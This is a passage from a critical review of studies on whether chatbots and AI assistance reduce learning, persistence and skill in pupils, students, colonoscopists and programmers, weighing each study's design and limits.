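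*Designing Against Deskilling*, the closest thing to a replication, was also short. It adapted the fraction task for 704 people in the UK. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who practised alone, but the difference was not significant. This doesn't contradict the earlier work, because with about 140 people in each of these groups, the result is compatible with anything from an 11-point loss to a five-point gain, including the six-point loss in the second experiment.

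The design also gave people less reason to rely on the chatbot. They knew beforehand that they would take the test without help, and the chatbot gave complete answers only if they explicitly asked, which fewer than 40% ever did. The researchers didn't measure skipping, so the finding on persistence still lacks an independent replication.

Studies with longer follow-ups have found opposite effects on learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher about a week later. They also enjoyed the work more. But in a 120-person experiment by Barcaui, cited by Fan, those who had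 studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A student who asks a chatbot to explain gene editing still has to understand the explanation, whereas someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem has nothing left to do. But both studies tested what people had learned, not how long they would keep trying. Longer studies of classrooms and professionals also mainly measure skill.

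Repeating the fraction experiment daily for a month with the same people could show whether persistence declines. If each session shifts expectations a little further, the AI group should skip more problems in the fourth week than in the first, and still give up sooner after a week without the chatbot. If the group has only missed some practice, a few days of ordinary exercises should close most of the gap.

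## Chatbots in schoolwork

The persistence experiments tested adults for about 15 minutes on problems that had no consequences for them. Pupils have exams to pass and spend months on the same subject, so they have more reason to learn even when a chatbot offers the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that introduced chatbots into mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school and then removed them. Pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than pupils who had never had one.

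### A trial in mathematics lessons

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in the study, in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost. They had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the course, on topics their teachers had already taught. In each session, the pupils first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without notes, textbook or chatbot.

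The groups differed only in which AI tool, if any, they had during practice. One had GPT Base, a chat page much like ChatGPT that ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had no AI.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Ordinary chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|
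| Grades on practice problems | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Grades in the exam without AI | 17% lower | No clear difference |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If pupils without AI averaged 30 out of 100 in practice and 50 in the exam, pupils with the ordinary chatbot would average about 44 and 41.5, and those with the tutor version about 68 and 50.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils often asked the ordinary chatbot for solutions and copied them. They did not think they had learned less or would do worse in the exam. In a trial in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who studied a text only with a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes, yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Pupils therefore can't be relied on to notice the problem and change how they study.

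The exam came right after practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the pupils were still behind a month later. It also doesn't show that they lost any ability they already had. They probably missed some of the practice that the other pupils got, which is also the most likely explanation for the lower scores in the fraction experiments.

### Why hints prevented the harm but added nothing

Pupils with the tutor version more often asked for help with a step or tried their own answer, so they did more of the reasoning themselves. That can explain why they didn't fall behind, but it is harder to explain why they didn't get ahead, since their practice grades were more than double those of pupils who worked alone.

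A practice grade measures the pupil and the chatbot together. Suppose that a pupil's learning is proportional to the number of problems she solves multiplied by the share of the reasoning she does herself. A pupil who solves 2.27 times as many problems with the tutor version would then learn as much as a pupil working alone if she did 44% of the reasoning on each (1 / 2.27). Pupils also learn something from problems they try and fail to solve, so the real share would have to be higher for the two groups to learn equally. A hint may also supply the first step, which pupils often have to find for themselves in an exam.

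The tutor version may still have had a benefit too small for the study to detect, and four sessions may have been too few to produce a larger one.

Later trials cast some doubt on the idea that withholding answers is what protects learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, describes an experiment with 199 US college students. Those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first gave encouragement and hints. In a trial with 241 German pupils, a chatbot with added prompts about study strategies or the value of the subject taught them no more than standard ChatGPT did. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor version both withheld answers and used guidance from teachers, and suggest that the substance and relevance of what a tool adds may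 also matter. That seems plausible, since a good explanation can teach more than a vague hint, but the Turkish trial can't separate the effect of the teachers' guidance from that of withholding answers.

### Whether students still know less weeks later

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation. A random half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and he told the others to use only course notes, books, library databases and ordinary web search. The surprise test after 45 days, mentioned with the persistence experiments, had 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%.

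The ChatGPT group had also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 points to 6.5, so shorter preparation may account for about 40% of it. This is a rough estimate because the students chose how long to work. A student who knew she would remember less might still think it worthwhile to use ChatGPT and spend the 2.6 hours it saved her studying another subject.

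Barcaui also says that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but his experiment can't show this. He didn't test anyone at the start, and he drew his forgetting curves by assuming that both groups knew everything on the first day. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate. Thirty-five students never took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. Each student prepared only one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so many questions were about topics that a student had at most heard classmates present. The trial is fair evidence that there was a lasting difference between the groups, but its evidence about the cause is weak.

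*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the paper on mathematics homework mentioned earlier, comes closer to showing gradual steering in ordinary life. It uses 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, covering US students from grade 5 to college before and after the release of ChatGPT. Some ALEKS problems are plain text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. According to Walker and colleagues, older students began spending less time on text problems than on graph problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to text problems fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 64%.

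The graph problems serve as the comparison group, so anything that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as a change in teaching or in the students who used ALEKS, would cancel out. The researchers didn't observe anyone using a chatbot, though, and something else may have affected text problems in the same period. FutureEd points out that one working paper can't settle how much students use AI or how much harm it does. But no experimenter gave these students a chatbot or told them to use it, and the effect appeared in work they did without a chatbot.

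### Brain recordings of people writing essays

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of chatbots and learning, and one of the smallest. In it, 54 people from the Boston area wrote essays on SAT topics. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. They stayed in the same groups for three sessions while sensors on their heads recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the signals from different parts of the brain were linked.

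Connectivity was generally weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT group also remembered less of their essays. In an interview, 83% of them couldn't quote a sentence they had submitted, compared with 11% of the other participants.

Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, four months after the study began. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written alone could now use it. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker brain connectivity, and Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on a chatbot builds up "cognitive debt", a harm to a person's thinking that remains after they stop using the chatbot.

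Eighteen people are far too few to support this conclusion. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design would have needed about 159 participants to reliably detect medium-sized effects. The analysis of the recordings also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the paper doesn't clearly explain its correction for them. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold.

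Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the paper's reporting. It states in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted their fourth essay more accurately than the other group, and in another that the reverse was true. In some frequency bands, brain connectivity was stronger with ChatGPT than with a search engine. Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, because a change of strategy or lower motivation could also cause it.

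No group kept its tool in the final session, so nobody knows how the recordings would have changed without the swap. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times. What looks like a cognitive debt from using ChatGPT could therefore be a difference in practice.

The result on quoting is harder to dismiss as chance, because 83% and 11% are so far apart. But it may not mean much, since people have little reason to remember a sentence they didn't write, and reciting one is a poor test of whether they understood the argument. The search-engine group did as well as the group without tools, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens memory. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay while a chatbot is writing it, but very little evidence about how this affects them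 afterwards.

### What students report about their own habits

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects. In spring 2025, 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted and used generative AI in their courses, and how they approached their work.

Students who reported using AI more also reported less reflection, meaning they checked their own understanding less often. Students one standard deviation higher in AI use scored, on average, 0.66 standard deviations lower in reflection. The link was weaker for critical thinking (0.41) and for the wish to understand why something works (0.21). Experience with AI didn't seem to protect students against these lower scores. Students who trusted AI more also used it more. Heavier use was also linked to confidence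 with computers, willingness to take risks and enjoyment of technology, so it wasn't confined to students who struggle with technology.

Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which heavy chatbot use weakens students' habits of thought, which leads them to use chatbots more. Their survey can't test this, because it measured each student once. Students who never cared much about understanding their coursework may simply have been quicker to hand it to a chatbot. The researchers say they report associations, not causes, although they often write of "effects".

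All the answers were also self-reports. Students who admit to using ChatGPT for everything may be just as willing to admit that they don't reflect, while those who want to appear diligent may understate their ChatGPT use and overstate their reflection. These differences in candor alone would produce a link between heavy use and low reflection. To find out which came first, researchers would have to survey the same students every term, starting before they use AI heavily, and give them tasks that measure critical thinking directly.

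### Trials in which AI tutors helped

In 2026, Google and the organisation Fab AI reported a trial with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini chatbot, in its guided-learning mode, in half of their mathematics lessons. The pupils worked in pairs towards goals their teacher set, and discussed the work as a class. After the trial, their mathematics scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher than those of pupils who had ordinary lessons. That gain would move an average pupil past about 10% of her peers.

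Google was testing its own product, and the trial doesn't show whether the gain lasted. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils. Still, the pupils learned more over two months with a chatbot, which suggests that chatbots in the classroom don't always replace thinking. Working in pairs may have helped, since a pupil who has to explain an answer to a partner can't simply copy it.

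Some trials report far larger gains. *How AI Affects Your Brain According to the Studies* (Romero, 2026) lists an experiment in which 194 Harvard students learned more than twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class. It also lists a World Bank trial in Nigeria, where about 800 pupils attended after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. In six weeks, they reportedly gained as much as in 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. That figure depends on how much pupils usually learn in a year. A gain of 0.3 standard deviations equals two years of school where pupils typically gain 0.15 a year, but only nine months where they gain 0.4. The sessions also gave pupils extra teaching, so the gain can't be attributed to the chatbot alone.

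Few trials have lasted a term or longer. Walker and colleagues list these:

| Place and year of paper | Participants | Length | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2026 | 770 high school students | Five months | Chose the order of programming exercises | 0.15 standard deviations higher than with a fixed order, in an exam without AI |
| Türkiye, 2026 | 28,833 economics undergraduates, online | One semester | Sent personal feedback and study advice | Slightly higher midterm scores, no clear change in final exam scores |
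| United States, 2025 | 155 mathematics undergraduates | One semester | Commented on proofs and answered questions | Better homework, no clear change in exams without AI |
| Brazil, 2021 | About 19,000 school pupils | One school year | Commented on essays | Better essays than pupils who got no feedback |

The gains in this table are small or come from comparisons that don't answer the main question. Both groups in Taiwan had the same AI tutor, so the trial shows that the order of exercises matters but doesn't show whether having a tutor is better than having none. The Brazilian system was older than ChatGPT and gave comments to pupils who would otherwise have had none. The American course is the closest to everyday use, and its results follow the usual pattern, in which students do better work while using AI but show no benefit when they work without it.

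Even an AI tutor designed for teaching can hinder pupils' work. When researchers added one to a mathematics program for 6,997 pupils at 20 US middle schools, the pupils worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better on a delayed test. When the program required three correct answers in a row before pupils could move on, those with the tutor did better on one item they had practised, but not on the test as a whole.

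A chatbot can also affect pupils who never use it. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial with Bastani and colleagues, later studied teachers' use of chatbots. In the spring of 2025, his team gave one to some of 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Türkiye, FutureEd reports. After a semester, pupils of the teachers who had the chatbot were less motivated and less confident than other pupils, although nobody had told them about it. Their exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been less effective before the trial.

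The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and changed little of what it wrote. Sungu sees this as the same mistake his pupils made when they copied solutions. The trial doesn't establish that unedited worksheets caused the loss of motivation, but it shows that one person's decision to use a chatbot can affect someone else.

### How little of the research can show cause

By the end of June 2026, Stanford's collection of research on AI in education held 1,686 papers. Walker and colleagues judged that 52 of them, about 3%, gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers they considered for their latest update, 201 used random assignment or a careful comparison group, but only 32 met the standard for strong evidence. Software did part of the screening and may have missed some papers that qualified.

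Those 52 papers suggest that students learn more when AI explains material or comments on their work than when it does the work for them, though neither use improves learning consistently. In many of these trials, students choose how to use the chatbot, so the difference in learning may partly reflect differences between the students who choose each use. In her Education Week report on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) stresses that almost all of the findings came with caveats.

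Summaries of the field can give a much rosier picture. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 found that AI helps, but the audit found serious flaws in this research that peer reviewers had missed. Results also depend on what a study counts as learning. Judged only by practice grades, both chatbots in the Turkish trial were a great success. *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports a 2026 finding by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that the gains students make with AI often disappear or reverse when they lose access to it.

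Causal studies still show little about long-term effects, good or bad. In the United States studies where AI tutors helped students, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. Most of the new trials also took place at universities, and findings about undergraduates who already know how to study may not apply to ten-year-olds.

### Bans and national adoption

School systems have had to decide without this evidence because pupils were already using AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school.

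In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City banned generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

Estonia arranged with OpenAI to provide a custom AI platform for its upper secondary schools. But it isn't introducing AI in earlier grades, because it wants children to build basic knowledge and skills first, according to EdSurge. Even in upper secondary school, the education minister plans for students to write by hand when they first learn something and use AI later for feedback.

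New York's "ban" and Estonia's "adoption" are therefore more similar than they sound. Both policies reserve the early years for practice without AI and leave room for it later. Los Angeles differs from both, since its moratorium implies that even older students have more to lose than to gain from AI for now.

Some evidence supports the idea that basic skills should come first. In a small experiment with 24 Canadian undergraduates, beginners wrote working programs with ChatGPT but often didn't understand them. The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone also gained more than the weaker ones. But those pupils were in grades 7 and 8, which New York's ban covers, and even the weaker ones may have benefited. A ban on all student use would prevent such lessons as well as copying.

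How effective a ban is also depends on where pupils do their work. A school can keep chatbots out of lessons but can't stop pupils from using them at home, and the ALEKS students put less effort into text problems when nobody was watching. If homework stays the same, a ban may do little about the use that seems most harmful. It would do more if teachers moved essays and problem sets into lesson time, though that would leave less time for teaching. Estonia's plan instead relies on students choosing to ask for feedback when they could ask for the answer. In the fraction experiment, most of the adults who had that choice said they had mainly asked for answers.

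No published results seem to show what either approach has done for learning. The American restrictions are three months old, and a fair test of Estonia's platform would need a comparison with similar students who didn't have it, and exams taken without AI. Even good results from Estonia wouldn't test its central assumption. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a student who is 16 today was about 12 then and had learned to read, write and do arithmetic without it. The first children who could have used a chatbot for homework from the start of school are still in primary school.

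## Doctors and programmers working without their AI tools

Most doctors and programmers learned their work before they had AI tools. If they do worse when a tool is switched off, they may have lost a skill they once had. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

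Hospitals judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

### Detection before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly three months before AI was introduced with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre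 after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%.

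A commentary in the same journal, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The doctors clearly found adenomas less often than before, but it is much harder to establish whether AI was the reason, because the study compared two periods and had no centres that went without AI throughout.

### What else changed that winter

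The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the decline remained about as large. They were less able to adjust for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for 37% of patients.

Those reasons matter because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, who may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could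 have left doctors tired or short of time. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase may have replaced screening work that it didn't count.

The detection rate on AI days is another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI system raised detection by about 20%. Doctors who had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients without it should therefore find them in about 34% with it, but the Polish doctors found them in 25.3%. Perhaps they had become less careful on AI days too, or perhaps the patients that winter had fewer adenomas. Data from similar centres without AI would have helped to settle this, because a seasonal change in patients would probably have appeared there as well.

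Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have inflated the results of earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial that compares their performance with and without AI will overstate the software's benefit. This concern is reasonable, but it assumes that AI caused the decline.

The decline also varied greatly between the centres:

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Rate without AI afterwards | Change in percentage points |
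|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Centre 3 contributed a large part of the total. Without it, the rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres. It explains the fall in the overall average less well, unless all four centres happened to have an unusually good autumn.

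The consequences for patients are also uncertain. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the change. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but there was no sign that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

### Lost skill or less vigilance

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. His doubt is reasonable, because the doctors were hardly out of practice. They had each done thousands of colonoscopies, and in the second period they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. The study recorded only about 39 AI-assisted ones per doctor.

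A loss of vigilance could happen faster. A doctor who has learned to expect the AI to mark growths may search the bowel wall less actively, and may keep doing so when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe the risk as looking for the software's markings instead of polyps. The eye-movement results fit this account, but they come from examinations with AI switched on, so they don't show that the habit continues without it.

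van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter published under the study's own title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere. A doctor might spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths are dangerous. This is a sensible possibility, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. It also lacked data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

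A doctor who has lost the ability to recognise a flat, pale growth needs retraining, but one who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, or a monthly report on how many adenomas she finds without AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their work generates a hypothesis, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

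A Norwegian trial has since tested doctors before, during and after a period with AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure didn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

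| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did clearly worse after losing AI than before having it. But the results for the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with those in Poland, are still compatible with a decline of up to about five points.

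The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, their final phase came well over a year after their first, and they should have improved in that time. If AI had held back their learning, this normal improvement could have hidden the loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. Such a recovery would fit reduced vigilance better than lost skill. Another explanation is that AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

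In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one hospital for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved even in those rooms. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also notes that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team. As in Norway, doctors may have improved over the years for other reasons.

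A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors at the same hospital found larger adenomas and cancers more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter proposes that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But it is hard to believe that distraction made doctors miss more than half of the cancers in the rooms with AI. Patients were not randomly assigned to the rooms, so more of those with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI.

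The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a rapid and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely, though a temporary loss of vigilance remains plausible.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Programmers often have to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how access to AI affects this learning. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools and so had no commercial interest in the result they obtained.

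One experiment involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and could use written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why other pieces fail.

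The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin's paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Either gap is a substantial loss after such a short task. It was widest on questions about finding errors. While working, people without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves.

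The AI group was not clearly faster, although everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Some participants spent several minutes composing a single question. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
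| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last three groups all tried to understand what they were doing. Their 12 members averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other 12 people averaged 33%. Copying the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to the scores.

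These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the chatbot. As in the fraction experiments, people who ask for explanations may already be more interested in the subject. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that access to the chatbot reduced learning, but only weak evidence about which ways of using it avoid this.

The quiz also came straight after the task, and nobody needed Trio for their job. A programmer who expected to use the library for years might have paid more attention. On the other hand, many programmers now use agents, which write and test code with little supervision. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they reasonably expect them to reduce learning more than a chatbot does, because people don't have to think about what to ask.

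### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Shen and Tamkin describe their result as an "erosion" of skills, but their participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and instead learned less than they would have without AI. The Polish doctors, by contrast, could already find adenomas without help, so a decline caused by AI would be a loss of existing skill.

To show that a doctor or programmer has lost a skill, researchers have to measure it before she starts using the AI tool and again after she has used it for a while. This method wouldn't reveal that a trainee never fully acquired a skill, because her performance may rise every year and still end up far below what she could have reached without the tool. Researchers have to compare her with a similar person who learned without it.

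An experienced doctor who has become careless may recover within weeks because she knows what a careful search involves, but a doctor who trained entirely with AI has no earlier skill to return to. She may not know what she is missing, and a hospital that introduced AI before she arrived would have no record of her performance without it.

The paper *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that the data now collected on AI use are poorly suited to detecting this problem. AI companies can see which tasks people do with their products, but not what those people could do alone. The records mostly cover people applying skills they already have, and don't show whether the next generation is developing those skills.

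A profession could lose a skill slowly if newcomers stopped learning it. Suppose careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread, and no newcomer learns the skill from now on. If nobody already in the profession forgets it, the share of people who have it falls by only 2.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, 75% would still have it, including nearly all the senior people. If an employer asked those senior people whether AI had made them worse, they would say it hadn't, even though nobody who joined the profession in those ten years had learned the skill.

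In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study on software development, most participants said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the design of whole systems. One participant said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". The sample is too small to show how common this is. If the pattern is widespread, newcomers will also hear less of what their colleagues have learned from experience. Even those who avoid AI could be affected if senior developers get out of the habit of teaching.

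### What office workers report about their own thinking

Most professions have no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so researchers often ask people about their own work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it, such as drafting a letter or summarising a report. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether various kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort because of AI.

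They reported critical thinking in 555 of the tasks, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they were more confident in AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own. Overall, they said that thinking took less effort with AI. They also said they spent less time producing material and more time checking it, adapting it and fitting it together.

The survey doesn't show that anyone's ability to think had declined. It includes no comparison with the same tasks done without AI, many of which may not have involved much critical thinking either. Less effort can also mean that a tool is useful. Someone who checks a summary in two minutes instead of writing one in twenty has saved effort, but their judgment isn't necessarily worse.

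People may also misjudge their own thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that critical thinking is hard to observe in oneself, so they asked about visible signs of it, such as checking a source. They gave participants examples beforehand, which made the question clearer but may also have suggested what a good answer looked like. Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In the Trio experiment, people without AI said they had learned more, and the quiz confirmed it. But the Turkish pupils didn't notice that copying solutions had hurt their learning.

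Surveys are still useful for finding out what people do and why. A worker who sends a chatbot's draft unchanged may have read it carefully and decided it needed no changes, or may not have read it at all. Asking her is a good start, and a test without AI can then show what she is able to do.

### When losing a skill matters

People don't need to keep every skill that a machine has taken over. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, and say that reallocating skill is not inherently harmful. If a tool is always available and does the job better than a person, people can spend their practice time on something else, and an employer who still insists on the old skill may be doing so for sentimental reasons.

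The strength of this argument depends on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose that AI raises detection by g percentage points when it is on, and lowers a doctor's unaided detection by d points when it is off. If it is off for a share f of examinations, patients as a group still benefit as long as:

f < g / (g + d)

A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection falls 6.0 points below the original rate when the software is off, patients would still benefit overall unless it was off for more than 57% of examinations. A brief breakdown would then be a poor reason to reject AI. In the Polish study itself, however, detection with AI was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, so there was no gain to offset the loss. That difference could be due to chance, but whether patients benefit overall still depends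 on how much the tool adds.

The calculation also treats failures as rare and independent. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire warns that AI support could suddenly become unavailable, for example in a cyberattack. If many hospitals used the same system, they might all lose it at once. Averages are even less useful in aviation, where one failure that the crew can't handle may kill everyone on board.

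People may also need a skill to check the tool while it is working. When software fails to mark a polyp, the screen looks the same as when there is no polyp, so the doctor can notice the error only if she is searching for polyps herself. A programmer who asks AI for code has the same problem, and the Trio learners with AI did worst at finding errors. People tend to accept wrong answers from a chatbot, and those who lack the skill are even less likely to catch them.

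Lee and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this as an irony of automation. The machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a person, who no longer gets the practice that would prepare her for them. Better tools make exceptions rarer, so the person is less prepared for each one. People's skill therefore becomes dispensable only if the tool is much more reliable than they are, or if its failures are obvious and leave time to get help.

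Newcomers may need the old skill to develop a higher one. A senior programmer who no longer writes routine code may judge a design well because she wrote such code for ten years. If juniors could learn to judge designs in some other way, they would lose little by skipping the routine work. No study described here followed juniors for long enough to show whether they can.

### Practising with the tool switched off

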